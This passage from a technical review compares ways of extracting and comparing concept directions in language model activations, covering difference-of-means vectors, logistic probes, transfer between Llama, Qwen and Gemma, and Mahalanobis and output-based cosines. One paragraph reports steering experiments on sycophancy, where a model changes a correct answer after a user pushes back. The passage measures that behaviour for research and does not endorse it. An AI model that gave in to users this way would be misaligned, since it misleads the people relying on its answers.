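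The three models were Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-3-12B. For truthfulness, the steering effect was the change in the log-likelihood of the true answer relative to the best false one. For sentiment, it was the change in the log-odds of positive words over negative ones at the end of a review.

A direction might appear to steer well only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker therefore compared all directions at the same level of side effect, measured as the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the steered and unsteered next-token probabilities on 200 neutral sentences. They steered with each direction at six strengths and interpolated to a small side effect shared by all directions. This controls for disturbance on neutral text, but not necessarily on the task itself.

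The best probes had λ close to τ. The best steering directions had λ between 10τ and 316τ in all six combinations of model and concept, which puts them closer to the difference of means, Δμ. For truthfulness, the direction at λ = τ had only 21 to 64 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ.

They then repeated the comparison at ten layers per model, giving 60 combinations. For each combination, they found the range of directions that performed within one standard error of the best, separately for probing and steering. The steering range was closer to Δμ in 59 combinations, although it overlapped with the probing range in four of them. The exception was an early layer of Llama where Δμ did not steer towards truthfulness. The pattern is consistent, although the 60 results are not independent because they share models and data.

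#### An unstable optimum

It is much less certain which direction steers best. For sentiment, Sadeghi and Becker chose the best λ on half of the held-out reviews and tested it on the other half, where steering with it had 27 to 56 per cent more effect than steering with Δμ. But they had extracted the directions from longer passages of the reviews than they used as steering prompts. When they used the same texts for both, the advantage disappeared in Llama and Gemma and fell to 31 per cent in Qwen.

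For truthfulness, no direction clearly beat Δμ at the main layer, but some did at other layers. Rotating activations towards a direction, instead of adding the direction to them, also favoured intermediate directions in Llama and Qwen. This is weaker evidence, because for those directions the rotation intervened more strongly on the task than on the neutral text. The experiment supports steering with a direction closer to Δμ than the best probe is, but it doesn't show that Δμ itself is best.

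#### Whether the cosine predicts the steering effect

If only the component along Δμ affected behaviour, we could predict how well each w_λ steers from its cosine with Δμ. At a fixed side effect, the effect of w_λ relative to that of Δμ would be this cosine multiplied by how many times larger a step we can take along w_λ than along Δμ. The table compares this prediction with the measured effects for truthfulness.

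| Model | λ = τ, predicted / measured | λ = 10τ, predicted / measured | λ = 100τ, predicted / measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.38 / 0.21 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 0.96 / 1.00 |
| Qwen | 0.33 / 0.25 | 0.79 / 0.80 | 1.11 / 1.12 |
| Gemma | 0.33 / 0.64 | 0.53 / 1.07 | 0.58 / 1.03 |

The prediction is good for Llama and Qwen, except at λ = τ, but too low by a factor of about two for Gemma. Sadeghi and Becker attribute this to a large component of Gemma's Δμ that is useful for neither probing nor steering. If such a component makes up a share s of the squared length of Δμ and is absent from w_λ, the prediction is too low by a factor of 1/(1 − s), so a factor of two means s is about half. This estimate is rough, but it illustrates how an inert component can lower a cosine without reducing the steering effect.

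The same component may explain why Gemma's Δμ steers well but is a poor probe for truthfulness, with an AUROC of 0.60.

### Carrying directions from one model to another

The cosine between directions from two separately trained models depends on each model's arbitrary choice of basis, even in the residual stream. We can rotate one model's activation space without changing the model's function, and this changes the cosine. If the models have different widths, the cosine isn't defined. Comparing the directions first requires a map from one model's activations to the other's.

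Sadeghi and Becker fitted linear maps between their three models on 12,800 neutral texts, without using any concept labels. Let M_AB be the matrix that predicts model B's activations from model A's, and M_BA the matrix for the reverse prediction. A steering vector is a displacement, so it goes forward:

v_B = M_AB v_A.

A probe needs model A's activation to compute its score. In model B we have to estimate that activation as M_BA h_B plus a constant, which gives the score w_Aᵀ M_BA h_B plus another constant. The probe for model B is therefore

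w_B = M_BAᵀ w_A.

If the two maps were exact inverses, with M_AB = A and M_BA = A⁻¹, these would be the two laws from the start of the section, Av and A⁻ᵀw.

#### How much survives the transfer

Six ordered pairs of models and two concepts give twelve cases. The transferred probes kept 81 to 91 per cent of the above-chance AUROC of the target model's own probe. The transferred differences of means (Δμ) kept 44 to 93 per cent of the steering effect of the target's own Δμ. The percentage kept was lower for steering than for probing in 11 of the 12 cases.

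Sadeghi and Becker decided in advance to count 80 per cent or more as strong sharing and less than 50 per cent as weak sharing. By these criteria, nine cases were inconclusive, mostly because the steering figure fell between the two thresholds. One case shared the probe but not the steering direction, and two shared both. Sadeghi and Becker therefore describe the difference as a tendency.

The gap is also smaller than it looks, because AUROC can't exceed 1. A very accurate probe can lose a third of its separation d′ and still keep about 85 per cent of its above-chance AUROC. Measured by d′, the transferred probes kept 65 to 79 per cent of their separation, and the steering figure was lower than the probe figure in nine cases, compared with 11 when measured by AUROC. The maps also predicted activations much less well on the concept texts than on neutral text, so some of the lost steering effect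 may reflect poor maps rather than a difference between the models.

#### Using the wrong law

There is stronger evidence that the two laws matter. In all twelve cases Sadeghi and Becker tested, steering vectors steered less well when transferred by the probe law than by the steering law. For truthfulness, Gemma's Δμ kept 62 per cent of the target's steering effect in Llama under the steering law, but had a slight effect in the wrong direction under the probe law. Probes transferred to Gemma by the steering law kept at most 17 per cent of the above-chance AUROC, compared with 86 to 91 per cent under the probe law.

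As a control, they also fitted a map that only rotates, as far as the models' different widths allow. The two laws coincide for such a map. It transferred probes about as well as the probe law did in ten of the twelve cases, so for most pairs a rotation aligns the models well enough for probing. They did not test steering with the rotation. The choice of law matters because the better-fitting regression maps also stretch the space.

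#### Similar effects at a cosine near zero

A low cosine between two steering vectors can be misleading. The sentiment directions transferred from Llama and Qwen had cosines of −0.17 and −0.02 with Gemma's own Δμ, no higher than those of directions computed from shuffled labels, yet they had 72 and 70 per cent of the steering effect of Δμ.

The inert component of Gemma's Δμ is again the likely reason. When Sadeghi and Becker compared directions at intermediate values of λ, which suppress that component, the cosines rose to 0.50 for Llama and 0.64 for Qwen. The cosines turned negative only at Δμ itself.

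## The difference of means as the standard choice

The direction of a probe depends on the penalty, the scaling of the data and the noise in the dataset. This part of the ambiguity would disappear if everyone extracted directions by the same simple rule. The usual candidate for such a canonical representative is the difference of means, Δμ.

### What determines the difference of means

Given a contrast set, a layer and a token position, computing Δμ takes two averages and one subtraction. There is no optimiser that might stop early, no penalty to tune and no inner product to choose. Δμ also transforms as a steering vector should, since replacing every activation h with Ah changes Δμ to AΔμ.

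Other formulas share these properties. For example, Σ₁Σ₀⁻¹Δμ, where Σ₁ and Σ₀ are the covariances of the two groups, also has no free settings and transforms in the same way as Δμ, but it can point in a different direction when the two covariances differ. The reasons to choose Δμ are therefore partly its simplicity and partly proofs that it is the best choice for certain purposes.

Im and Li give one such proof. Suppose that each positive activation h₊ has a paired negative activation h₋, and that we want the single vector v that best turns the negatives into the positives. The average squared error is

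E‖h₊ − h₋ − v‖²,

and setting its derivative to zero gives v = E[h₊ − h₋], which is Δμ. The formula uses Euclidean length, but the mean minimises the expected squared distance under any inner product, so the answer would be the same.

In the idealised contrast set described earlier, Δμ recovers the constant shift exactly, whereas the first principal component of the paired differences, which some steering methods use, is undefined because identical differences have no variance. (Software that skips the usual step of subtracting the mean would return the right direction, up to its sign.)

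The theorem concerns only distances between activations, but Im and Li also tested behaviour by steering Llama-7B-Chat on multiple-choice questions about seven traits, such as corrigibility and wealth seeking. For every trait, Δμ gave the target answer a higher average probability than the three alternative methods did. For corrigibility, the average probability was 86 per cent with Δμ, compared with 79 per cent with a classifier's weights and 64 per cent with each of two principal-component methods.

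Part of this advantage may come from length. The principal components had length 1 and the classifier's direction was as long as the standard deviation along it, while Δμ kept its natural length. All four methods used the same six multipliers, from 0.5 to 3, so the experiment is stronger evidence for Δμ as a ready-made steering vector than for the direction of Δμ.

Δμ also has sampling error. Suppose that the true difference has length L, the average within-class variance per dimension is τ, and each class has n independent examples. The error in the estimate then has a squared length of about 2dτ/n. If the noise is spread over many directions, two estimates from separate samples have a cosine of about

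L² / (L² + 2dτ/n).

With d = 4096, τ = 1 and L = 9, this is 0.50 for 100 examples per class and 0.91 for 1,000. A low cosine between two differences of means can therefore result from small samples alone.

### From a probe back to the class difference

Multiplying a probe w by Σ, the covariance of all the activations, converts it into an activation pattern. Each coordinate of Σw is the covariance between that coordinate of the activation and the probe's score, so the pattern describes how activations vary with the score. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (Fel, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to a 2014 neuroimaging paper by Haufe and colleagues, which distinguished the weights that best detect a signal from the pattern that the signal produces in the measurements.

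For the Fisher discriminant, the pattern is a multiple of Δμ. If a share π of the examples is positive, the total covariance is the within-class covariance plus a term for the gap between the means:

Σ = Σ_W + π(1 − π)ΔμΔμᵀ.

Multiplying the Fisher discriminant by this matrix gives

ΣΣ_W⁻¹Δμ = (1 + π(1 − π)ΔμᵀΣ_W⁻¹Δμ) Δμ.

The expression in brackets is a positive number, so it changes only the length of Δμ. Sadeghi and Becker use this identity to explain why the best probe differs from the class difference.

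The two datasets from the section on probes provide a check. Both have Δμ = (1, 0), but their best probes have a cosine of only 0.105. With equally large classes, the calculation is:

| | First dataset | Second dataset |
|---|---|---|
| Noise correlation | +0.9 | −0.9 |
| Probe w | (1, −0.9) | (1, 0.9) |
| Σ_W w | (0.19, 0) | (0.19, 0) |
| Term for the gap between the means | (0.25, 0) | (0.25, 0) |
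| Activation pattern Σw | (0.44, 0) | (0.44, 0) |

The cosine between the two patterns is 1.

Patterns also remove the ambiguity that comes from directions in which the data hardly vary. If u is in the null space of the centred training data, then Σu = 0, so w and w + u have the same pattern. Similarly, changing a probe's weight on a nearly constant coordinate barely changes its pattern. In the earlier example with a second coordinate of standard deviation 0.1, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) had almost the same accuracy but a cosine of −0.8, whereas the cosine between their patterns is above 0.999.

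#### When the pattern is not the class difference

We have to multiply each probe by the covariance of its own dataset. Multiplying the second dataset's probe by the first dataset's Σ gives (2.06, 1.8), which has a cosine of only 0.75 with Δμ.

The probe must also correct fully for the noise. Otherwise, neither Σ_W w nor the pattern is a multiple of Δμ. For example, when Δμ itself is used as a probe on the first dataset, its pattern is (1.25, 0.9), which has a cosine of 0.81 with Δμ. Researchers should therefore not multiply a difference of means by Σ.

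A high cosine between two patterns may also mean very little, because Σ amplifies directions of high variance. Suppose one of 4,096 directions has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others. The patterns of two random probes then typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.99, because both lie almost entirely along that direction. The right baseline is the cosine between patterns of random probes, computed with the same Σ, not the 0.016 expected for random vectors.

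Anyone with the labelled data can compute Δμ directly and doesn't need the pattern. The pattern is useful mainly to someone who has only the probe's weights and some unlabelled activations from the same distribution, because Σ can be estimated without labels.

#### Shuffling away the correlations

We can also avoid the tilt by removing the correlations within each class before fitting the probe. Within each class, we shuffle the values of each coordinate across the examples, independently of the other coordinates, so an example may get its first coordinate from one text and its second from another. This leaves the class means and the variance of every coordinate unchanged, and only chance correlations remain within each class. Repeating the shuffle to create more artificial examples can reduce those.

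The within-class covariance is now a diagonal matrix D of variances, so the best probe is D⁻¹Δμ. In both datasets above, the variances are equal and the result is (1, 0). Shuffling yields the direction of Δμ only if all coordinates in which the class means differ have the same within-class variance. Otherwise, the probe still puts more weight on the lower-variance coordinates.

The result also depends on the axes. If we rotate the first dataset by 45 degrees, the noise in the two coordinates becomes uncorrelated, with variances of 1.9 and 0.1. Shuffling then changes nothing, and the best probe is still the tilted one. Since we can rotate a model's residual stream without changing its outputs, a direction that depends on the axes is a poor standard. Multiplying D⁻¹Δμ by D removes this dependence, but it gives Δμ, which we could have computed without shuffling.

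### A comparison across 150 probes

In real models, probe weights can be far from both the pattern and Δμ. Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, compared all three on 25 reasoning tasks. They had Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B solve questions step by step (chain of thought) and saved the activation at every generated token. They then inserted each activation into a second run whose prompt asked only for the answer. They labeled an activation "recovering" if the second run gave the correct answer and "failed" if it did not.

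For each task, they trained logistic probes with a ridge penalty at three late layers to predict this label, for a total of 150 probes across the two models. At the main layers, the average AUROC on held-out questions was 0.84 for Llama and 0.80 for Qwen. To measure stability, they split each task's questions into five parts and trained each probe five times, leaving out a different part each time. They then used the similarity of the least similar pair among the five versions.

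| Median cosine | Llama | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Activation pattern and Δμ | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Probe weights and activation pattern | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| Least similar pair of probe weights | 0.82 | 0.84 |
| Least similar pair of Δμ | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The least similar patterns also had a median cosine of 0.99.

The agreement between the pattern and Δμ is less surprising than it looks, because it nearly follows from how logistic regression works. Let y be the label (0 or 1) and p the probability that the probe predicts. Without a penalty, training stops when the average of (p − y)h is zero, and the intercept makes the average of p equal the average of y. Therefore

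Cov(h, p) = Cov(h, y) = π(1 − π)Δμ

on the training data. The pattern uses the probe's score instead of p, but the two covariances point in the same direction if the activations are normally distributed. Mehrafarin and Konstas computed all three vectors on the probe's own training activations, where this relation should nearly hold if the penalty is weak. The 0.99 therefore confirms that the conversion works for ordinary logistic probes, not only for the Fisher discriminant. It is not independent evidence that Δμ is the direction the model uses.

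The stability results are more informative, although they overstate the stability of every method because any two of the five versions share about 75 per cent of their training questions. By the earlier formula for overlapping samples, a cosine of 0.99 for Δμ corresponds to about 0.96 between independent samples. If the same formula held for the probe weights, their cosines of 0.82 and 0.84 would correspond to only about 0.3. That figure is rough, because the errors of a logistic probe need not overlap in the same way as those of a mean. But it suggests that probes trained on different questions from the same task could have a low cosine, while the differences of means would point in almost the same direction.

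### Theoretical arguments for editing along the class difference

#### The worst case

EleutherAI argues that editing activations along the difference of means, Δμ, is optimal in the worst case. One version of the argument supposes that later layers detect the concept through a linear score wᵀh, where h is the activation and w is unknown. The only assumption about w is that the score is higher on average for positive examples, so wᵀΔμ > 0. Adding αΔμ to an activation, with α positive, then raises the score for any such w.

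No other direction has this guarantee. Let u be the unit vector along Δμ, let v be any other unit vector, and let c be their cosine. For the score with weights w = u − v,

wᵀu = 1 − c > 0 and wᵀv = c − 1 < 0.

This score is higher on average for positive examples, yet steering with v lowers it. In the first dataset, for example, the score could have weights (1, 2). Steering at strength 1 with the probe (1, −0.9) then lowers the score by 0.8, whereas steering with Δμ raises it by 1.

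The guarantee covers the sign of the effect but not its size. It holds for every informative linear score, including many the model may never compute. If we knew how the later layers detect the concept, we might be able to choose a more effective direction.

#### Removing a concept

Δμ has a similar status when we want to remove a concept from the activations. EleutherAI reports that neutralising the direction of Δμ is necessary and sufficient to erase all linearly available information about a binary concept. Removing the direction of a good probe is not enough. If we project the activations of the first dataset onto the line perpendicular to (1, −0.9), the class means still differ by (0.45, 0.50), and a new probe has an AUROC of 0.63. If we remove the component along Δμ instead, the class means coincide and no linear probe does better than chance.

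When the label of every example is known, the edit is even simpler. A general formula from EleutherAI reduces for a binary concept to

h′ = h − (y − π)Δμ.

This shifts each class along Δμ until both means equal the overall mean.

#### A model of how activations arise

Fel and colleagues make explicit what has to be true for Δμ to be the direction of the concept. They write an activation as

h = z_c v_c + z v + ε,

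where z is the value of the concept of interest and v its direction, z_c and v_c are the value and direction of another concept, and ε is noise with any covariance. If z varies independently of z_c and ε in the contrast set, the covariance of h with z is Var(z)v, because the other terms contribute nothing. For a binary concept, Δμ is then a positive multiple of v.

They also describe Δμ as a compromise between predicting the concept and following directions in which activations vary. For a unit direction x, let V be the variance of the activations along x and R² the squared correlation between xᵀh and the label. With equally large classes,

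R²V = (xᵀΔμ)² / 4,

which is largest when x points along Δμ. More generally, we can maximise R²V^γ. At γ = 0 the result is the Fisher discriminant, at γ = 1 it is Δμ, and as γ grows it approaches the first principal component.

Fel and colleagues tested this family on an image model, DINOv2. They trained classifiers to distinguish land birds from water birds in photographs where the background always matched the type of bird. A penalty discouraged each classifier from relying on a chosen background direction. If the direction was right, the classifier should also recognise birds on mismatched backgrounds. With the Fisher discriminant, accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61 to 63 per cent. This accuracy rose quickly towards γ = 1 and stayed roughly level up to γ = 2. One of the two classifiers did best near γ = 1.5, about 1.5 points above its result with Δμ.

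This is good evidence for choosing Δμ over the Fisher discriminant when we want the direction in which a concept moves the activations. It doesn't single out γ = 1, and Fel and colleagues say they use Δμ because it is the only direction on the plateau with a closed formula.

### Unwanted properties in the contrast set

The independence condition fails when the two groups also differ in a property that nobody meant to include. Suppose that

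h = za + qb + ε,

where z is 1 for positive examples and 0 for negative ones, q is the unwanted property, and the noise has the same mean in both groups. Subtracting the group means gives

Δμ = a + (E[q | z = 1] − E[q | z = 0]) b.

Δμ contains the unwanted direction b in proportion to how much the groups differ in q. For example, let a = (1, 0) and b = (0, 2), and suppose 80 per cent of the positive examples and 20 per cent of the negative ones have the unwanted property. Then Δμ = (1, 1.2), whose cosine with a is 0.64. More examples make the estimate more precise, but it still converges to (1, 1.2) rather than a.

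A probe can be less affected because the unwanted property varies within each class. This variation acts as noise, so the property gets little weight. If both coordinates also have independent noise with a standard deviation of 0.3, the Fisher discriminant has a cosine of 0.99 with a. Converting this probe into its activation pattern would bring the unwanted component back, since the pattern is again a multiple of Δμ. If every positive example had the unwanted property and no negative example did, no method could separate the two properties from these data.

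The best remedy is a contrast set in which only the concept varies. To find the background direction, Fel and colleagues placed each of 64 birds on both a land and a water background and subtracted the means, so differences between the birds cancelled exactly. If such pairs are unavailable but q is known, we can compute Δμ separately among examples with and without the unwanted property, then average the two differences. In the example, both differences equal a.

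Position may be a confounder in the chain-of-thought study. Activations from earlier in a chain were more likely to recover the answer, so the recovering and failed groups differ in their average position. To test how much position alone explains, Mehrafarin and Konstas shuffled the labels among activations at the same position. Probes trained on these labels had an average AUROC of 0.55 for Llama and 0.53 for Qwen, so the original probes detect much more than position. But Δμ could still have a substantial position component if activations change a lot along the chain, and that component would also be very stable across training runs. Computing the difference separately at each position would remove it.

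#### Concepts that do not shift activations uniformly

A concept may shift activations differently in different contexts, so even a balanced contrast set does not guarantee a single meaningful direction, and Δμ then depends on the mix of examples. Suppose the shift is (1, 0) for questions and (0, 1) for statements. With equal numbers of each, Δμ is (0.5, 0.5). If 90 per cent of the examples are questions, Δμ is (0.9, 0.1), and the cosine between the two results is 0.78.

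Mehrafarin and Konstas found that averaging directions over contexts can remove what made them useful individually. For each question, they built a direction from its own chain by subtracting half of the failed mean from the recovering mean, and rotated the activation of the direct prompt to point along it. Average accuracy rose from 46 to 85 per cent in Llama and from 52 to 86 per cent in Qwen. When they instead used the average of these directions over a whole task, accuracy was 46 per cent in Llama and 50 per cent in Qwen, no better than without the intervention. A task-level Δμ involves the same kind of averaging, although these directions are not exactly differences of means.

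Researchers who use the same formula can also choose different contrast sets. Fel and colleagues computed three differences of means for sycophancy, which they measured as how often a language model changed its answer after a user challenged it. One compared activations before and after a stage of training. The other two compared replies that gave in with replies that held firm. In one of these, the replies were bare answer letters, and in the other they included a short phrase of agreement or disagreement. Steering with the phrase version was the most effective, and moved the rate of changed answers between 0 and 90 per cent. But this vector may also contain the difference between apologetic and confident wording. Whether that is unwanted depends on what the researcher means by sycophancy.

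### What the difference of means leaves unresolved

Δμ contains every average difference between the groups, whether or not later layers respond to it. Two contrast sets could therefore give Δμs that point in very different directions but have the same effect on the output, like (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) in the earlier toy model. The large inert component in Gemma's Δμ is probably a real example. Using Δμ removes the arbitrary choices in extracting a direction but not the ambiguity on the output side.

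Δμ also may not be equivalent to a steering vector found by gradient descent. If it isn't, it can't be a canonical representative in the strict sense, which must belong to the equivalence class it represents. Only an experiment can establish whether the two vectors have the same effect. No counterpart of Σw converts the trained vector into Δμ, because the trained vector was fitted to the model's outputs rather than to labelled activations.

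Δμ is also often a weaker classifier than a probe that corrects for noise, as in Sadeghi and Becker's three models. This is a good reason not to use it for detection, but a weaker objection to using it for comparison, where the aim is to describe how the groups differ.

A more serious problem for comparison is that Δμ can be zero while the concept is still present. Fel and colleagues applied LEACE, a method that makes the class means equal, at a middle layer of DINOv2. Linear probes for the background then performed close to chance there, but a nonlinear probe still had an AUROC above 0.98 because the classes had different covariances. Two layers later, linear probes worked again. If the true Δμ is close to zero, an estimate of it is mostly sampling error, and its cosines with other directions are meaningless.

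Even when two Δμ vectors are well estimated, their cosine can be misleading if a few coordinates are much larger than the rest. Suppose two differences of means both have a value of 2 in one coordinate, and their remaining parts are perpendicular and have length 1. Their cosine is 4/5 = 0.8, although they agree in only one coordinate out of thousands. If that coordinate has a standard deviation of 20 and the others have a standard deviation of 1, a shift of 2 is small compared with its normal variation. Dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation lowers the cosine to 0.01.

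The value of 0.8 correctly describes how far the average activations move, while 0.01 describes the same movements relative to how much activations usually vary. We can compute Δμ without an inner product, but we need one to compare two such differences. The ordinary cosine gives the most weight to the coordinates with the largest shifts.

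## Inner products that discount the ambiguous part

The ordinary cosine counts all components of a vector equally, even those that make no difference to how well the vector does its job. We can weight the components with a symmetric matrix M instead:

cos_M(u, v) = uᵀMv / √(uᵀMu · vᵀMv).

M can be any such matrix for which uᵀMu is never negative, and the identity matrix gives the ordinary cosine. If Mn = 0, adding n to u does not change the value of the formula. M therefore determines which differences between two vectors count. These should be the differences that change the scores, for probes, or the output, for steering vectors.

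### Comparing probes by their scores

For probes, the natural choice is M = Σ, the covariance of the activations in some test data. The product uᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, and uᵀΣu is the variance of the first probe's scores. The cosine under this inner product, known as the Mahalanobis cosine, is therefore the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data.

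If the activations do not vary along n, the probes w and w + n have a Mahalanobis cosine of 1. Directions along which the activations vary little get little weight. In the earlier example, where the second coordinate had a standard deviation of 0.1, the probes (1, 3) and (1, −3) were almost equally accurate but had an ordinary cosine of −0.8. Their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.93. Changing the coordinates of the activations does not affect the Mahalanobis cosine, because the probes' scores stay the same.

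The Mahalanobis cosine is also easy to compute. At d = 4096 the matrix Σ has more than 8 million distinct entries, but we don't need to estimate them because we can score a set of unlabelled activations with both probes and correlate the scores. With 1,000 independent examples, the standard error is at most about 0.03 if neither probe was trained on them.

The Mahalanobis cosine has a different chance baseline, however. In the earlier example, where one of 4,096 directions has 1,000 times the variance of each of the others, two random probes typically have a Mahalanobis cosine of about 0.16 in absolute value, ten times the 0.016 typical of the ordinary cosine. It is larger because both probes' scores depend partly on that one direction.

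### How well each cosine predicts transfer

Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, tested whether the cosine between two probes predicts how well one works on the other's data. They used three models and 24 datasets: ten on truthfulness, six on gender classification and eight on general language tasks such as recognising sentiment or topic.

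For each pair of tasks A and B, they trained a logistic probe on A and a reference probe on half of the data from B. They computed the cosine between the two probes, estimating Σ from the same half of B, and then measured the AUROC of A's probe on the other half. The table gives R², the share of the variation in AUROC that a linear fit on the cosine explains. The last column uses only the diagonal of Σ, which weights each coordinate by its variance and ignores correlations.

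| Model and tasks | Mahalanobis cosine | Ordinary cosine | Diagonal of Σ only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, truthfulness | 0.98 | 0.44 | 0.44 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, gender | 0.98 | 0.72 | 0.68 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, general language tasks | 0.94 | 0.06 | 0.00 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, truthfulness | 0.94 | 0.53 | 0.44 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, truthfulness | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.72 |

On the general language tasks, the ordinary cosine was almost useless for predicting transfer. Rescaling each coordinate by its standard deviation, a common shortcut shown in the last column, was no substitute for using the full covariance.

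#### Why the relationship is so close

Ying and colleagues derive a formula for the Mahalanobis cosine between any probe w and the Fisher discriminant r = Σ_W⁻¹Δμ of the test data. With equally large classes, Σ = Σ_W + ΔμΔμᵀ/4. Let d′ be the separation of w on the test data, as before, and D the separation of r, which is the largest possible. If we scale w so that wᵀΣ_W w = 1, then wᵀΔμ = d′ and

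- wᵀΣr = d′(1 + D²/4)
- wᵀΣw = 1 + d′²/4
- rᵀΣr = D²(1 + D²/4).

The Mahalanobis cosine is therefore

(d′/D) × √((1 + D²/4) / (1 + d′²/4)).

We can apply the formula to the probes (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9) from the two datasets with opposite noise correlations. On the second dataset, (1, 0.9) is the Fisher discriminant, with D = 2.29, and (1, −0.9) has d′ = 0.54. The formula gives 0.35, compared with an ordinary cosine of 0.105. Neither value is high, which is appropriate because (1, −0.9) has an AUROC of only 0.65 on these data.

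D is fixed for a given dataset, so the cosine and the AUROC depend only on d′. Both level off at similar rates as d′ grows, so plotting one against the other gives nearly a straight line. When D is large, the slope at the centre is 1/√π, or about 0.56, for every dataset. The line bends near the top because AUROC can't exceed 1.

A probe's scores have a correlation of d′/√(4 + d′²) with the labels. The Mahalanobis cosine is the transferred probe's correlation divided by the reference probe's. If the reference probe separates the classes almost perfectly, its correlation is close to 1, so the cosine is approximately the transferred probe's correlation.

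This seems to have happened here. Ying and colleagues report a D above 20 for every dataset, which would mean practically perfect classification. But they calculated D on the data used to fit the reference probe. Most datasets supplied at most 2,000 examples for this, fewer than the 4,096 dimensions of Llama-3.1-8B, so near-perfect separation on these data means little.

The high R² is then less remarkable, because it mostly confirms that a probe's correlation with the labels on one half of a dataset predicts its AUROC on the other half. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that the method needs labelled test data, and anyone who has those labels can measure the AUROC directly. Their result is more useful as an interpretation of the Mahalanobis cosine than as a substitute for testing a probe. It is also good evidence that the ordinary cosine leaves out most of what determines transfer.

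#### Where the prediction fails

Replacing logistic probes with differences of means lowered R² from 0.98 to 0.79. The second dataset shows why. The reference there, Δμ = (1, 0), is a mediocre classifier, so a high cosine with it doesn't indicate accuracy. The probe (1, −0.9) has a Mahalanobis cosine of 0.96 with Δμ but an AUROC of only 0.65, while the probe (1, 0.9) has a cosine of 0.59 and an AUROC of 0.95.

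A difference of means is a displacement of the activations, so comparing two of them calls for M = Σ⁻¹, which measures each shift relative to how much activations normally vary. This is the full version of dividing each coordinate by its standard deviation. It is also consistent with the Mahalanobis cosine, since

(Σu)ᵀΣ⁻¹(Σv) = uᵀΣv.

Two probes thus have the same cosine under Σ as their activation patterns have under Σ⁻¹, as long as every calculation uses the same Σ. The drawback of Σ⁻¹ is that it gives the most weight to the directions with the least variance, where small errors in the estimated covariance matter most. Using Σ⁻¹ usually requires many more examples than dimensions or some regularization.

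Ying and colleagues describe three other failures. Using Σ_W instead of Σ reduces the Mahalanobis cosine to d′/D, which does not level off as AUROC does, and R² falls to 0.83. When the classes overlap heavily, each dataset has its own slope, and a single line had an R² of 0.67 in simulations with D between 0.1 and 2. The slope also depends on class balance, and R² fell to 0.84 in simulations where the share of positive examples ranged from 0.4 to 50 per cent.

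#### Which test data to use

The Mahalanobis cosine describes two probes on a particular dataset, and it can change completely on another. For the probes (1, −0.9) and (1, 0.9), with a class difference of (1, 0) and a variance of 1 in the first coordinate within each class, it takes these values:

| Second coordinate in the test data | Mahalanobis cosine |
|---|---|
| Variance 1, correlation −0.9 with the first | 0.35 |
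| Variance 1, uncorrelated | 0.21 |
| Variance 0.01, uncorrelated | 0.99 |
| Variance 10, uncorrelated | −0.73 |

All four are correct. The probes give almost the same scores when the second coordinate hardly varies and nearly opposite ones when it dominates. A Mahalanobis cosine therefore means little unless researchers name the data used to compute Σ. The covariances of two tasks being compared can also give different values, so a table of such cosines may not be symmetric.

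### Comparing steering vectors by their effects

For steering vectors, the counterpart of Σ is M = E[JᵀJ], averaged over prompts. Then uᵀMv is the average dot product of Ju and Jv, the first-order changes that the two vectors make to the logits. A high cosine under M means that the vectors push the logits in similar directions.

In the three-dimensional example where the two logits equal the first two coordinates, JᵀJ keeps those coordinates and discards the third. The vectors (1, 0, 3) and (1, 0, −3) have an ordinary cosine of −0.8 but an effect-based cosine of 1. For (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3), the cosine falls from 0.9 to 0.

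The effect-based cosine also works when the null space is only approximate. In the earlier example where n had 1 per cent of the effect of v, the ordinary cosine between v + 5n and v − 5n was −0.92, but their effect-based cosine is at least 0.995.

#### Logits or probabilities

Some changes to the logits hardly affect the output, such as raising every logit by the same amount or doubling the odds of a token with a probability of one in a billion. To discount these as well, we can use the probabilities p of the next token. For small α, steering with v produces a Kullback–Leibler divergence of about

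(α²/2) (Jv)ᵀF(Jv), with F = diag(p) − ppᵀ,

so the corresponding choice is M = E[JᵀFJ]. The product uᵀMv is now the covariance between the two logit changes when tokens are drawn with probabilities p, averaged over prompts.

This version can give a very different cosine. If the two logits in the example belong to the only two tokens in the vocabulary, the cosine between (1, 0, 3) and (0, 1, 3) is −1 instead of 0, because raising one token's probability lowers the other's. In a large vocabulary the difference is usually small. For example, if two vectors each raise only the logit of a different token, and each token has a probability of 1 per cent, their cosine is −0.01. The appropriate version depends on whether equivalence means the same logits or the same probabilities.

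#### What it costs

Computing the full Jacobian takes a lot of compute, but we don't need it to compare a few vectors. We can run the model on each prompt once without steering and once with each vector, subtract the unsteered logits from the steered ones, and average the products of the differences. For ten vectors and 200 prompts, this takes 2,200 runs. Finding every column of J this way would take one run per coordinate for each prompt, or about 820,000 runs at d = 4096.

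If we run the model at the strength researchers use, the differences also include the higher-order effects that J misses. Including them would matter for the hundreds of orthogonal code-writing vectors, which the first-order account could not explain.

These cosines also need their own baseline. If about seven directions accounted equally for nearly all of the effect on the output, two random vectors would typically have an effect-based cosine of 1/√7, or 0.38, so a cosine of 0.4 would be unremarkable. Researchers can measure the baseline by including random vectors in the same runs. They should also check individual prompts, because the average gives the most weight to prompts on which steering changes the logits most.

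#### A published use at the last layer

Existing work has mostly applied such metrics to problems other than the cosine between steering vectors. Sarkar and Deka, for instance, use the average of JᵀJ to count how many dimensions matter. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) use the probability version to turn a probe into a steering vector. They work with the final activation, just before the unembedding, where J is the unembedding matrix. M is then the covariance of the tokens' unembedding vectors under the model's next-token distribution.

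Instead of adding the probe w itself to the activation, they look for the change v that raises the probe's score by a given amount while disturbing the output as little as possible. To first order, this means minimising vᵀMv with wᵀv fixed, and the solution is

v ∝ M⁻¹w.

This is the calculation that gave the Fisher discriminant, with M in place of Σ_W. Because M changes as the probabilities change, the method takes many small steps and recomputes M at each one.

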